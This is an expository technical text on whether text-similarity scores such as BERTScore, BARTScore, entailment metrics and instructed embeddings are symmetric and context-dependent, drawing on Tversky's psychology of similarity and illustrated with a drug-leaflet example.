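The candidate drops the condition about the rash in the first order and adds it in the second. Precision and recall distinguish the two cases, but F1 is 0.62 in both. An engineer who keeps only F1 can't tell from the score whether the candidate dropped or added content, even though Hugging Face's BERTScore code returns all three numbers.

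The correspondence is looser with real token vectors. The ratio model has a single quantity for what the two texts share, while BERTScore measures it separately from each text. In the version with the fever, ten of the candidate's words have a match but only nine of the reference's do, because "a" counts twice in the candidate. F1 is still symmetric, since swapping the texts only exchanges precision and recall, and their harmonic mean doesn't depend on their order.

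Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 because it was the most reliable of the three in their translation tests, but the differences there were small. On German sentences translated into English, the correlation with human judgments was 0.541 for precision, 0.546 for recall and 0.550 for F1. The differences were much larger for image captions, where the researchers compared twelve captioning systems by how often people judged their captions at least as good as a human one. The correlation with these judgments was −0.11 for precision, 0.89 for recall and 0.32 for F1. A likely reason is that a bland caption contains little that could fail to match, so it scores well on precision, whereas recall favours captions that cover what people mentioned. Twelve systems are few, but a gap of this size suggests that combining the two directions can make a score much less reliable than one direction alone.

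### Weights for rare words

BERTScore has an option to count rare words more heavily, on the grounds that "rash" says more about a sentence than "the". The weight of a word *w* is its inverse document frequency,

$$\mathrm{idf}(w)=-\log\frac{\text{number of references containing }w}{\text{number of references}}$$

with a small correction for words that no reference contains. Precision and recall become weighted averages, in which each token's best match counts in proportion to the token's weight.

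This can break the symmetry of F1 only if a swap changes the weights. If the weights stay fixed, a swap just exchanges precision and recall, and F1 stays the same. But the method computes the weights from the references alone. In modern-bert-score's *Source code for modern_bert_score.bert_score*, a reimplementation of the method, the program builds one table of weights from the list of references and uses it for both sides. If a user swaps the two lists, the program computes the weights from the former candidates instead, so the weights change and F1 can change too.

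Suppose the hospital's writers use "tablets" in 90 of 100 sentences, and the model, which prefers "medication", uses "tablets" in 10 of 100. Before the correction, "tablets" has a weight of 0.11 when the writers' sentences are the references and 2.30 when the model's are. If two texts share only this word, and each has one other word with a weight of 1 and no match, their F1 is 0.10 with the writers' sentences as references and 0.70 with the model's.

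Although extreme, the example shows that the asymmetry comes from the vocabulary of the whole batch, not from which of the two texts omits or adds something. Computing the weights once from a separate collection of sentences removes the asymmetry. The weighting helped little in the translation tests, though it raised the correlation of recall for captions from 0.89 to 0.92.

### Conditional probabilities

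A probability offers a more natural way to build direction in, because the probability of *b* given *a* generally differs from that of *a* given *b*. Zhang, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *Circles are like Ellipses, or Ellipses are like Circles?*, used this to look for asymmetry in word embeddings. Their human data came from three collections of free associations, in which people see a cue word and name another word that it brings to mind. The share of people who answer *b* to the cue *a* estimates P(*b*|*a*), and the asymmetry of the pair is

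$$\log P(b\mid a)-\log P(a\mid b)$$

A positive value means that *a* evokes *b* more readily than *b* evokes *a*. In all three collections, this asymmetry was strong when *a* was a kind of *b* and much weaker when the two were opposites.

The researchers then estimated the same probabilities from models. For models that give each word one fixed vector, they projected the vector of *b* onto the direction of *a* and converted the result into a probability by comparing it with the projections of all other words in the data. For BERT, whose vectors change with the sentence, they took Wikipedia paragraphs containing both words, hid *b*, and averaged the probability BERT gave it.

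On about 30,000 word pairs from the largest collection, the asymmetries of word2vec, an early embedding method, had a rank correlation of 0.05 with people's. The correlation rose to 0.27 when each word had two vectors, one as the cue and one as the response, both of which word2vec already learns in training. GloVe, another early method, reached 0.41, and the larger version of BERT reached 0.49. Language models thus capture part of the direction in human associations. But association, like relatedness, is too weak a test for preserved meaning, because a word can bring its opposite to mind, as "hot" does with "cold".

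*BARTScore* extended the idea to whole texts. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, took BART, a model that reads one text and writes another, and measured how probable it finds a given output. The score of a text *y* given a text *x* adds up the log probabilities of the tokens of *y*, each conditional on *x* and on the tokens before it:

$$\text{BARTScore}(x\to y)=\sum_{t}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

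Given the full leaflet sentence, "Stop taking the tablets" should be easy to produce, since every word is in the input. Given only the shorter sentence, the model has to generate the mention of the rash with nothing in the input to suggest it, so the score should be lower.

Yuan and colleagues chose the direction to suit the task. To check a summary's facts, they scored the summary given the source document. To measure how much of a reference the summary covers, they scored the reference given the summary. For translation, they averaged the scores in both directions between reference and candidate, which makes the result symmetric.

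Later users have changed this last property, perhaps without meaning to. *Improving LLM-Powered EDA Assistants with RAFT* (2025), which evaluates chatbots for chip designers, rescales BARTScore by dividing the score of the reference given itself by the score in each direction, then averages the two results. Swapping the two texts changes both numerators to the score of the candidate given itself, so even the average can now depend on the order.

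### One-way entailment

Entailment has a direction by definition, and the output of a model trained to recognise it can serve as a score. In *MENLI*, Chen and Eger (2022) used models that take two texts together and return the probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neutrality. They combined these in five ways, such as entailment alone or entailment minus contradiction. They computed each combination from reference to candidate, from candidate to reference, and as an average of both, which made 15 possible scores.

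No direction was best in every case. When summaries were compared with a human reference, the best score ran from candidate to reference, rewarding summaries that entail the reference. When there was no reference, the score ran only from source document to summary, because a summary need not entail everything in its source.

For translation, the best score depended on the test. An average of both directions always agreed best with human ratings. The other test checked whether a score rated a faithful paraphrase of the reference above a near copy with a planted error, and a one-way score from reference to candidate always did best. Most of the planted errors, such as a wrong number or name, put something into the candidate that the reference doesn't support, and this is the direction that exposes them.

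For their main comparison in translation, Chen and Eger used the average entailment probability. It identified the faithful paraphrase in 85% and 87% of cases with two entailment models, against 65% for BERTScore's F1. All of these scores are symmetric, so symmetry can't explain the gap of at least 20 points. Unlike BERTScore, the entailment models were trained to separate entailment from contradiction, and they read both texts at once.

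Averaging both directions, which makes the score symmetric, reduced errors in one comparison. BARTScore chose correctly in 67% of cases when it scored only the candidate given the reference, and in 78% when it averaged both directions. Entailment scores correlated less well with human ratings of individual translations, at about 0.45 compared with 0.62 for BERTScore.

### Directional comparisons of embeddings

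All these methods have to run a model again for each pair of texts, or at least match all the tokens in the pair. Other researchers have kept one embedding per text and changed only how they compare the embeddings.

The simplest change to cosine similarity is to divide the dot product by one embedding's length instead of both. Feng and Watanabe (2026) tested this for search in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*. Dividing by only the query's length gives a score equal to the cosine times the length of the document's embedding. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way, so their cosine is 1. The score is 10 if (6, 8) is the document's embedding and 5 if (3, 4) is.

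With one of their models, this raised the average score from 7.4 to 12.7 out of 100 on a search benchmark that requires reasoning. On a standard test of sentence similarity, the same kind of change lowered the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.79 with cosine to about 0.4. Feng and Watanabe point out that this test treats similarity as symmetric by definition, giving each pair of sentences one rating whatever their order. A score gains nothing on such a test by getting the direction right, so cosine's success on it isn't evidence that direction is unimportant.

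The one-sided score resembles the item-bias account of human ratings because it multiplies a symmetric similarity by a property of only one item. A document with a long embedding gets a higher score with every query it resembles at all. *PROMPT2BOX* (2026), which maps entailment between prompts, includes a related score that multiplies the cosine by the difference between the two embeddings' sizes, so swapping the embeddings reverses the score's sign.

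A more flexible method gives each text two representations, one for each role. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Aware Neural Convex Divergence Heads for Asymmetric Representation Learning*, left the embeddings as they were and trained two projections, *P*ₛ for the source of a relation and *P*ₜ for its target. In the simplest case the resulting distance is

$$D(x,y)=\tfrac12\,\lVert P_s x-P_t y\rVert^2$$

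Suppose that an embedding is a single number, 1 for "celery" and 3 for "food". If both words have the same role, and that role leaves their numbers unchanged, the distance is ½(3 − 1)² = 2 in either order. If the source role triples the number and the target role leaves it unchanged, the distance is ½(3 − 3)² = 0 from celery to food and ½(9 − 1)² = 32 from food to celery. The trained system, which uses a more general distance, gave 0.16 from celery to food and 1.93 from food to celery.

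The researchers measured how often a system preferred the true direction of a relation to its reverse. Symmetric scores can do no better than 50%, because they are the same in both directions. On sentence pairs from SNLI, a large entailment dataset, the system was right 83% of the time with separate roles and 65% without them. On a smaller dataset called SICK, it was right 65% and 56% of the time. The sentence embeddings came ready-made from Sentence-BERT, so they already contained some information about direction that a cosine ignores. Length may explain part of this, since the first sentence in SNLI is usually longer than the one it entails.

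The version without separate roles has an asymmetric formula, but on pairs of words such as celery and food it scored the right direction higher only 39% of the time, which is worse than guessing. An asymmetric score is useful only if its asymmetry follows the relation that the user cares about. Accounting for direction also reduced accuracy when Huang and colleagues tried to predict which papers cite which. Cosine ranked a true citation above a random paper 93% of the time, compared with 87% for the system with separate roles.

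### Tversky neural networks

Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning (2025), in *Tversky Neural Networks*, took asymmetry directly from the psychology by building the contrast model into a neural network. The obstacle was that the contrast model works with sets, where a feature is either in or out, while training needs quantities it can adjust in small steps.

Their solution represents each feature as a vector *f*ₖ with as many dimensions as the object vectors. An object *x* has the feature if the dot product *x*·*f*ₖ is positive, and the product measures how much of the feature it has. The salience of an object is the sum of these amounts. For each feature that two objects share, the network combines the two amounts, for instance by taking the smaller one or multiplying them, and then adds up the results. For the distinctive features of *a*, one option is to add up the amounts of the features that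 *a* has and *b* lacks. Another is to take the features that both have, but *a* in a greater amount, and add up the differences. These sums replace *f*(*A*∩*B*), *f*(*A*−*B*) and *f*(*B*−*A*) in Tversky's formula. Training sets the feature vectors as well as the weights θ, α and β, so nobody has to list the features in advance.

Here is a small case with two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two objects, *a* = (2, −1) and *b* = (1, 3). Object *a* has 2 of the first feature and none of the second, because its second product is negative. Object *b* has 1 of the first and 3 of the second. If we take the smaller amount for shared features and the first option for distinctive ones, the objects share 1, *a* has nothing of its own, and *b* has 3. With θ = 1, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2:

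- *a* to *b*: 1 − 0.6×0 − 0.2×3 = 0.4
- *b* to *a*: 1 − 0.6×3 − 0.2×0 = −0.8

The cosine of the two vectors is −0.14 in either order.

The researchers used this similarity mainly to replace ordinary network layers, which use dot products to compare an input with learned prototypes. A single new layer can compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on, which a single ordinary layer cannot. Training found the solution only from some starting values.

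In image recognition, they replaced the last layer of ResNet-50, a standard network. When they trained only that layer, accuracy on a dataset of bird species rose from 36.0% to 44.9%. When they trained the whole network from its usual starting point, accuracy rose only from 83.6% to 83.7%. The new layer also had more parameters than the old one.

They ran a similar test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In one comparison of models trained from scratch, the new layers reduced perplexity from 136 to 126 with 35% fewer parameters. Starting from OpenAI's trained weights gave much better models. The best of these used ordinary layers and had a perplexity of 19.99, compared with 20.46 for its Tversky counterpart.

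After training, α was larger than β, as Tversky's focusing hypothesis predicts if the input is the subject and the prototype the referent. But the networks were trained to classify images or predict words, and none of the experiments tested whether one text preserves the meaning of another. The gains also don't show that asymmetry helped, because the new layer is also nonlinear and can represent functions that the old one can't.

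A third text can also introduce direction. *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (2026) proposes comparing two documents given a third. Swapping the reference with the document that sets the condition changes what is left to compare, even though the method uses a symmetric function and no unequal weights.

### Which scores are symmetric

The table shows what happens to each score when reference and candidate exchange places.

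| Score | Symmetric or directional? | Setting that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, dot product | symmetric | directional if the program embeds the two sides differently |
| BLEU | directional | precision with a penalty for short candidates |
| ROUGE, basic form | directional | recall |
| BERTScore precision or recall | directional | a swap turns one into the other |
| BERTScore F1 | symmetric | without rarity weights, or with a fixed table of weights |
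| BERTScore F1 with weights from the references | directional | only because a swap changes the weights |
| BARTScore, one way | directional | the user chooses the direction |
| BARTScore, average of both ways | symmetric | rescaling by the reference's own score can break this |
| Entailment probability, one way | directional | the user chooses the direction |
| Entailment probability, average of both ways | symmetric | none |
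| Cosine times the length of one embedding | directional | symmetric for embeddings of equal length |
| Distance with separate source and target roles | directional | training has to align it with the relation |
| Tversky similarity layer | directional | symmetric if α = β |

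## How context changes similarity, for people and for scores

In research on embeddings, "context" usually means the words around a word. The second premise of the argument against embedding scores is about the context of a comparison, such as the question someone wants to answer. Iordan, Giallanza and colleagues (2019), in *Context Matters*, give the example of a bear and a bull. Among other animals, people may judge them similar because of their size. People would judge them very different in a discussion of financial markets, where a bull expects prices to rise and a bear expects them to fall.

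An embedding model can pick up a word's financial meaning if the text mentions markets, but it can't take into account why someone is comparing two texts if neither text gives the reason. One user may want to know whether two leaflets give the same dose, and another whether they have the same tone, but both get the same cosine similarity.

### Goodman's argument

In 1972 the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that calling two things similar is empty until someone says in what respects. Yearsley, Pothos and colleagues summarise his point in *Context effects in similarity judgments*: any two objects can count as arbitrarily similar, depending on which of their properties we consider. A drug leaflet and a bus timetable, for example, are both in English, shorter than a novel and lighter than a brick. We could go on listing such similarities forever, and differences too. We therefore can't measure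 how similar the two are by counting properties unless we first decide which properties matter, and that decision largely determines the answer.

People comparing two things often agree, without saying so, on which respects matter. Tversky observed that someone comparing the USA with the USSR will usually assume the question is about countries and think of politics, geography and culture. He expected more trouble with artificial figures that vary in, say, colour and shape. People sometimes find it hard to judge the overall similarity of such figures and use only one of the two properties.

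Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *C-STS*, put the problem into a formula. Suppose that each condition *c*ᵢ picks out a separate aspect of two sentences. Their overall similarity is then

$$\mathrm{sim}(s_1,s_2)=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{sim}_{c_i}(s_1,s_2),\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

where *w*ᵢ is the weight that a reader gives to aspect *i*. Readers don't report these weights, and two readers may use different ones.

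One of their sentence pairs shows how much the weights matter. The first sentence describes a windsurfer skimming the water, and the second a surfer riding a wave. On a scale from 1 to 5, the pair's similarity is 5 for "the base of the object", because both people stand on similar boards, but 1 for "the way the object is propelled", because wind moves one and a wave moves the other. If only these two aspects count, and the base has weight *w*, the overall similarity is 5*w* + 1(1 − *w*) = 1 + 4*w*. A reader who cares mostly about equipment (*w* = 0.9) would answer 4.6, and one focused on propulsion (*w* = 0.1) would answer 1.4. Naming one aspect in the question removes the ambiguity by setting that aspect's weight to 1.

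### The diagnosticity principle

Tversky also claimed that the similarity of two items changes with the other items in the set, even when nobody specifies the respect in which to compare them. In his contrast model, a feature's salience depends partly on its diagnostic value, which is how useful it is for sorting the items in the set. Being real has no diagnostic value among bears, cats and whales, since they are all real, but it gains some when the set also includes a centaur and a mermaid.

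According to Tversky's diagnosticity principle, people sort the items in front of them into groups and give more weight to the features that define those groups, which makes items in the same group seem more alike. To test this, he showed people a neutral face and asked which of three other faces was most similar to it. Everyone saw the same frowning face and the same smiling face, but the third face was a second smiling one for one group of 50 people and a second frowning one for another. He ran the same kind of test with countries, using 20 pairs of sets and two groups of 35 people.

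| Target | Third option | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral face | second smiling face | frowning 44%, smiling 42%, third option 14% |
| Neutral face | second frowning face | frowning 12%, smiling 80%, third option 8% |
| Austria | Poland | Sweden 49%, Hungary 36%, Poland 15% |
| Austria | Norway | Sweden 14%, Hungary 60%, Norway 26% |

People's choices followed how others had sorted the same items. When the set had two smiling faces, people usually grouped the neutral face with the frowning one, and when it had two frowning faces, they usually grouped it with the smiling one. In the set with Poland, 60% grouped Austria with Sweden, but in the set with Norway, 96% grouped it with Hungary. Austria is an unusually strong case. Across all 20 pairs of sets, the third country shifted choices by an average of 9 percentage points.

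Tversky's extension effect follows from the same principle. A feature shared by every item in a set has no diagnostic value, so adding items that lack it can make the original items seem more alike. Lennart Sjöberg had reported that string instruments seemed more similar to one another when the set also included a clarinet. But their ratings might have risen only because people spread their ratings over the whole scale, whatever the set contains, and gave the low ratings to pairs that included the clarinet.

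Tversky avoided this problem by using only pairs of neighbouring countries, so no list contained a pair from two different continents, which would have attracted low ratings. One group rated eight European pairs, such as Italy and Switzerland, and another rated eight American pairs, such as Brazil and Uruguay. Two further groups rated four pairs of each kind. The average similarity rating was still higher in the mixed lists (p < 0.05), where being European or American distinguished some countries from others.

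### Replications and the problem of split votes

In 1995, Medin, Goldstone and Markman proposed a simpler possible explanation for the results with faces and countries. Suppose half of all people think a neutral face looks more like a frowning one, and the other half think it looks more like a smiling one. If the set has one frowning face and two smiling ones, the frowning face gets 50% of the choices. If it has two frowning faces, they split that 50%, and each may get about 25%. The first frowning face's share has halved, although nobody has changed their mind about which faces look alike. Psychologists call this a substitution effect.

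A rough check of Tversky's figures shows that split votes could account for most of the Austria result but only a small part of the result for faces. If everyone who chose Norway would otherwise have chosen Sweden, Sweden's share in that set would be 14 + 26 = 40%, compared with 49% in the set with Poland. That leaves 9 points of the original 35-point difference unexplained. The same correction for the faces gives 12 + 8 = 20%, compared with 44%, which leaves 24 of the 32 points.

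Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated both experiments with at least two and a half times as many people and registered their plans in advance. They updated the list of countries because some no longer existed. Each person first chose the most similar option, as in the original, and then ranked all three. The rankings remove the problem of split votes because they show whether a person placed the frowning face above the smiling one, regardless of where they placed the third face.

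The table gives the shift in percentage points between the two versions of each set. A positive number means the shift was in the direction Tversky predicted.

| Material | People | Shift in choices | Shift in rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 254 Dutch students | −2.8 | −2.9 |
| Faces | 202 online workers in the US | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| Countries | 198 Dutch students | 7.8 | −1.2 |
| Countries | 201 online workers in the US | 4.4 | 1.2 |

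Evers and Lakens report an average shift in choices of 4.75 points (the simple mean of the four rows is 6.9). When they pooled the studies, the effect on choices was 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.43. For rankings it was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.25. They reproduced Tversky's pattern in people's choices, but found no reliable effect in rankings, which remove the influence of split votes. The interval for rankings still includes an effect as large as the one for choices.

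Split votes explain the country results well, because the shift disappears in the rankings. They don't explain the results for faces, where choices and rankings agree within each study but the two studies disagree. The online workers showed a shift that was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01), but the Dutch students saw the same drawings and showed no shift. Evers and Lakens suggest that the effect may exist only for features that people can see, or that the online result was a false positive. Earlier evidence is also mixed. A 2005 study of the faces found no significant shift among Chinese and Australian participants, while an unpublished experiment with geometric shapes found a small one in rankings (55%, compared with 50% expected by chance).

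The extension effect escapes this objection, because people rated pairs instead of choosing between options. Evers and Lakens didn't try to reproduce it.

### Two effects that may cancel out

In 2022, Yearsley and colleagues proposed another reason why the diagnosticity effect is hard to reproduce. Adding an option could also have the opposite result, which consumer choice researchers call the attraction effect. For example, a restaurant can become more popular when a slightly worse restaurant of the same kind is added to the list. If similarity judgments are subject to both effects, the two may cancel out in a study that mixes the conditions for each.

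To separate them, the researchers used drawings that differed only in size. In their first experiment, 210 people saw a target spiral and chose the most similar of three others. The sizes went up in steps, each 1.1 times the one before. Two of the three spirals were the same number of steps from the target, one smaller and one larger, and that number varied from one to eight. The third, the distractor, was also one to eight steps from the target, on the same side as one of the other two.

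The results changed as the distractor moved further from the target. In some trials, both options were four steps from the target. When the distractor in these trials was two to four steps away, people preferred the option on the opposite side from it, as the diagnosticity principle predicts. When the distractor was six to eight steps away, people showed the attraction effect: they preferred the option on the same side as the distractor, which was clearly a better match than the distractor.

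A second experiment, with 210 people and vertical lines, produced the same change, but only when the distractor was longer than the target. The result for shorter distractors is hard to interpret because the researchers' checks showed that people did not perceive the steps in length on that side as equal.

Yearsley and colleagues outline a model that allows for both effects. For an item *A*, a target *T* and other items that form the context, it is

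$$\mathrm{Sim}(A,T;\text{context})=\mathrm{Sim}(A,T)+\alpha\cdot\text{Focusing}-\beta\cdot\text{Distracting}$$

Focusing covers thoughts that lead from the context to *A* and then to *T*. For instance, thinking of elephants first may bring to mind what hyenas and lions have in common. Distracting covers thoughts in which the context comes between the two items and interrupts the comparison. The weights α and β are free parameters, unrelated to those in the contrast model.

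The attraction effect is the stronger part of this evidence, because split votes can only take support away from an option that resembles the distractor. The other half of the pattern doesn't answer Evers and Lakens's objection. People chose one spiral and didn't rank them, so when the distractor was the same size as one option, the two could have split the votes. Judging the length of a line is also very different from judging the meaning of a sentence.

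### Naming the respect

This dispute concerns comparisons in which people aren't told which aspect to compare. The effect of context is much easier to see when the aspect is specified. In Tversky's terms, people asked how politically similar two countries are give every non-political feature a weight of zero. The two surfing sentences moved from one end of the similarity scale to the other when the specified aspect changed.

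The sentence pairs in *C-STS* can't show how often context matters this much, because the workers who wrote the conditions had to find, for every pair, one respect in which the sentences were similar and one in which they differed. Different workers then rated the similarity, and they agreed fairly well. In a sample of 100 items with three raters each, agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People can therefore judge similarity in a stated respect without much confusion about what the question means.

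In the hospital leaflet example, the reference is "Stop taking the tablets if you develop a rash", and one version adds "and a fever". The instruction is the same, but the added words change when the patient should follow it. An editor needs both the instruction and the condition to match. The reversed version, "Keep taking the tablets if you develop a rash", gets the instruction wrong. It would deserve a high score only if the score were meant to measure whether the sentences are about the same topic, which training on related texts makes an embedding suited to do. Missing context can therefore explain part of the reversal error, but fixing it requires a score that can take the editor's criteria as input and apply them correctly.

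### Embeddings for one domain

An early way to add context was to choose the training text. Iordan and colleagues trained one word2vec model on about 70 million words of Wikipedia articles about animals and another on roughly 50 million words about transport. They compared the models' cosines with people's similarity ratings for all 45 pairs of ten animals, such as bear and cat, and all 45 pairs of ten vehicles.

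| Training text | Correlation with ratings of animals | Correlation with ratings of vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Animal articles | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Transport articles | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| All of English Wikipedia | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Wikipedia and books (BERT) | 0.42 | 0.67 |

Embeddings trained on all of Wikipedia predicted people's ratings of animals far worse than embeddings trained only on the animal articles, even though all of Wikipedia contains about 30 times as much text. Adding the transport articles to the animal articles also lowered the correlation with those ratings, from 0.71 to 0.53.

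The researchers also tried to recover the context without retraining, by finding directions in the embeddings that correspond to features such as size. For animals, they took three large ones (lion, giraffe and elephant) with vectors *h*₁ to *h*₃ and three small ones (bird, rabbit and rat) with vectors *l*₁ to *l*₃. The direction for size is the difference between the two averages:

$$d_{\text{size}}=\tfrac13(h_1+h_2+h_3)-\tfrac13(l_1+l_2+l_3)$$

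An animal's position along this direction estimates its size. With the embeddings trained on animal articles, these estimates correlated at 0.93 with people's ratings of size, but the correlation for danger was only 0.58. The direction depends on the domain, and for vehicles it runs from skateboards and scooters to spaceships.

They found 12 such directions for each domain and learned a weight for each direction from people's ratings. To test the weights, they left out all nine pairs that involved one animal, learned the weights from the other 36 pairs, and predicted the ratings of the nine. The best correlations were 0.75 for animals and 0.78 for vehicles, about 90% of the maximum possible given how much the raters agreed with one another.

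This method is close to Tversky's idea that context changes the weight of each feature. But the researchers chose the features, and learning the weights required human ratings from the same domain. The method also gives every user in a domain the same weights. The weights can differ between animals and vehicles, but not between a question about a bear's size and one about its diet. The 2019 results predate the current embedding models.

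### Conditional textual similarity

Deshpande and colleagues gave the model the question itself. In conditional textual similarity, each item has two sentences, a condition in ordinary words, and a human rating from 1 to 5. One way to compute the score is to embed each sentence together with the condition and compare the results:

$$\mathrm{sim}_c(s_1,s_2)=\cos\big(f(s_1;c),\,f(s_2;c)\big)$$

Here *f* is the embedding model. The score is symmetric because both sentences get the same condition *c*, but it can change when *c* changes. Symmetry and independence from context are therefore separate properties, and an engineer can remove one without the other.

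The researchers took the sentences from captions of similar photographs and removed pairs that shared too many words or seemed unrelated. This left pairs whose overall similarity was unclear, so a model had to use the condition. The final collection has 18,908 items.

SimCSE, a sentence-embedding model, had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.88 on an ordinary similarity test, but only 0.02 on this one without further training. The second number is so close to zero because almost every pair appears twice in the data, once with a condition that makes it similar and once with a condition that makes it different. A score that ignores the condition is the same in both cases, so it can't rank the similar one higher.

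Further training used this pairing directly. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the embeddings of the two sentences under the condition that makes them similar, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their embeddings under the other condition, one training objective is to reduce

$$\max\big(\lambda+\cos(n_1,n_2)-\cos(p_1,p_2),\,0\big)$$

The penalty is zero when the cosine under the first condition exceeds the cosine under the second by at least λ. If λ is 0.2 and the two cosines are 0.7 and 0.6, the penalty is 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.7 = 0.1, and training will push the cosines further apart.

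After training, the best version of SimCSE reached 0.48. A cross-encoder, which processes both sentences and the condition together, reached 0.43. Another version, which embedded the sentences and the condition separately and then combined them, reached only 0.35. That version would have needed the least computation, because a program could store each sentence's embedding and reuse it for every new condition. GPT-4, prompted with instructions and a few examples, reached 0.44.

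These results are for models from 2023, so they don't show what current models can do. Some of the gap may also come from errors in the ratings. *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity* (2024) re-annotates the 2,834 items in the validation set. It turns each condition into a question and uses the answers to find errors in the original labels. For example, if the condition is "the sport being played" and the answer for both sentences is tennis, a low rating is probably wrong.

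### Embeddings that take instructions

Many current embedding models accept an instruction along with the text. *Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (2025) describes two designs. InstructOR joins the instruction to the text and is trained contrastively on many instructions. InBedder treats the instruction as a question and builds the embedding from an answer that it generates. Both have to embed every text again for each new instruction, which takes a lot of computation for a large collection.

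According to *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026), an older embedding model that wasn't trained with instructions can't follow one added to its input. The paper proposes getting the context from a language model that can follow instructions. Just before it answers, the language model gives more attention to some words of the text than to others. The method uses these attention values as weights when it pools the embedding model's token vectors into one embedding. For a question about when to stop the tablets, "rash" could then count for more than "tablets".

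Search systems usually save work by adding the instruction only to the query. With an instruction *p*, a query *q* and a document *d*, the score is

$$\cos\big(f(p;q),\,f(d)\big)$$

The program can store the document embeddings and use them for every instruction.

Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Your Prompt Should Do More*, tested how much instructions change what such a search finds. They used eight embedding models and about 50 instructions, including irrelevant ones and a string of random letters. Relevant instructions gave better results on average, but irrelevant ones often did almost as well. When one of the strongest models searched for answers to science questions, the random letters were among the instructions that worked best.

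The researchers also measured whether an instruction moves a question towards its answer *a*:

$$\cos\big(f(p;q),f(a)\big)-\cos\big(f(q),f(a)\big)$$

For the model examined most closely, most of the retrieval instructions made this difference negative on the science questions, meaning that they moved the question away from the answer.

Ordinary search tests don't expose this weakness because their collections contain possible answers but no other versions of the question. Myntti and colleagues therefore added one paraphrase of each question to the collection. The paraphrase is closer in meaning to the question than the answer is, but the model's instruction is to find the answer. The table shows how often the smallest Qwen3 embedding model ranked the right text first, before and after extra training. The question answering test uses SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and the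 translation results are averages over eight languages.

| Task | Model | Original collection | With unrelated questions or sentences | With paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | before | 72.4% | 68.5% | 1.4% |
| Question answering | after | 70.6% | 70.2% | 47.0% |
| Translation | before | 84.4% | 76.9% | 10.2% |
| Translation | after | 83.7% | 83.3% | 56.9% |

The small drop with unrelated texts shows that the size of the collection isn't the main problem. When the collection contained paraphrases, the model nearly always ranked the paraphrase first before the extra training, but the right answer was still among the top five results for 78% of questions.

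The extra training taught the model that the right match depends on the instruction. When the instruction asked for an answer, the answer was the right match, and in half the examples the paraphrase was one of the wrong ones. When it asked for a similar text, the roles were reversed. Without paraphrases as wrong matches, the same training didn't improve results on this test, so practice with the task alone doesn't explain the gain.

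Two of the eight models already follow simple instructions well. With the best instruction and language, they ranked the right translation first in more than 95% of cases, even with English paraphrases in the collection. The other six fell to between 25% and 67%. On the science questions, the best model scored only 21% without paraphrases, and none scored above about 6% with them.

These tests measure search, not whether a candidate text preserves the meaning of a reference. They do show that including an instruction in the input does not guarantee that the score will reflect it. A hospital that instructs an embedding model to compare only the conditions for stopping a drug would have to test it on pairs of texts that differ only in those conditions.

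### Conditioning on a third document

*Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)*, the framework from November 2026, measures how similar two documents are after removing the effect of a third. Conditional textual similarity instead measures how similar two texts are in a particular respect. SCS is meant for cases such as a law that may draw on several theories of ethics. The theories all use words like "harm" and "fairness", so they all resemble the law, and SCS is meant to isolate what each one contributes.

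The method treats each document as a set of words, without repetitions, endings or very common words. For a target *T*, a reference *R* and a conditioning document *C*, it removes the words that *R* and *C* share from both *R* and *T*, and computes the cosine of what is left:

$$\mathrm{SCS}(T,R\mid C)=\frac{|T\cap(R\setminus C)|}{\sqrt{|R\setminus C|\cdot|T\setminus(R\cap C)|}}$$

The numerator counts the words that the target shares with the reference but not with the conditioning document.

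This framework is only theory so far, and its one demonstration uses sets of letters in place of documents. Two sources have the same ordinary similarity to a target, 0.375, but one of them shares most of its letters with another source. After conditioning on each of the other sources and averaging, the two score 0.313 and 0.386. The score also can't test whether two texts are the same, because it can equal 1 for different texts. For example, if *R* = {a, b, c}, *T* = {a, b} and *C* = {b, c}, conditioning on *C* leaves only "a" in both *R* and *T*.

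We can apply the formula to the leaflet, using another of its sentences, "Keep taking the tablets if you develop a cough", as the conditioning document. The reference shares "take", "tablet" and "develop" with this sentence. Removing those words leaves "stop" and "rash" in the reference and "keep" and "rash" in the reversed candidate. One word matches, so the score is 1/√(2×2) = 0.50. Without conditioning it was 4/5 = 0.80, so removing the stock phrases has made the change easier to detect. But the faithful rewording, "If a rash appears, discontinue the medication", still scores lower than the reversal. It has four words left and only "rash" matches, which gives 1/√(2×4) = 0.35, because the method can't match "discontinue" with its synonym "stop".

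## Similarity, equivalence and acceptable substitution

A symmetric score is unsuitable only if swapping the reference and the candidate should change the verdict. That depends on what the evaluator wants to know: how similar the two texts are, whether they mean the same thing, or whether one can replace the other.

### Three relations

Graded similarity gives each pair of texts a number *s*(*a*,*b*) that is higher when the texts are more alike. The definition doesn't require *s*(*a*,*b*) to equal *s*(*b*,*a*). The two are always equal under cosine similarity but can differ under Tversky's contrast model.

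Equivalence is a yes-or-no relation. If *a* ⊨ *b* means that *a* entails *b*, then

$$a\equiv b\quad\text{if and only if}\quad a\models b\ \text{ and }\ b\models a$$

Swapping the texts only swaps the two halves of this condition, so equivalence is symmetric by definition. Two texts can also be equivalent relative to a question if they give the same answer to it, and that relation is symmetric too.

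Equivalence is also transitive, meaning that if *a* is equivalent to *b* and *b* to *c*, then *a* is equivalent to *c*. A threshold check isn't transitive, even with a symmetric score. Suppose three embeddings lie in a plane at 0, 30 and 60 degrees. Neighbouring embeddings have a cosine of 0.87, but the outer two have one of only 0.50. With a threshold of 0.8, the check matches the first text with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third.

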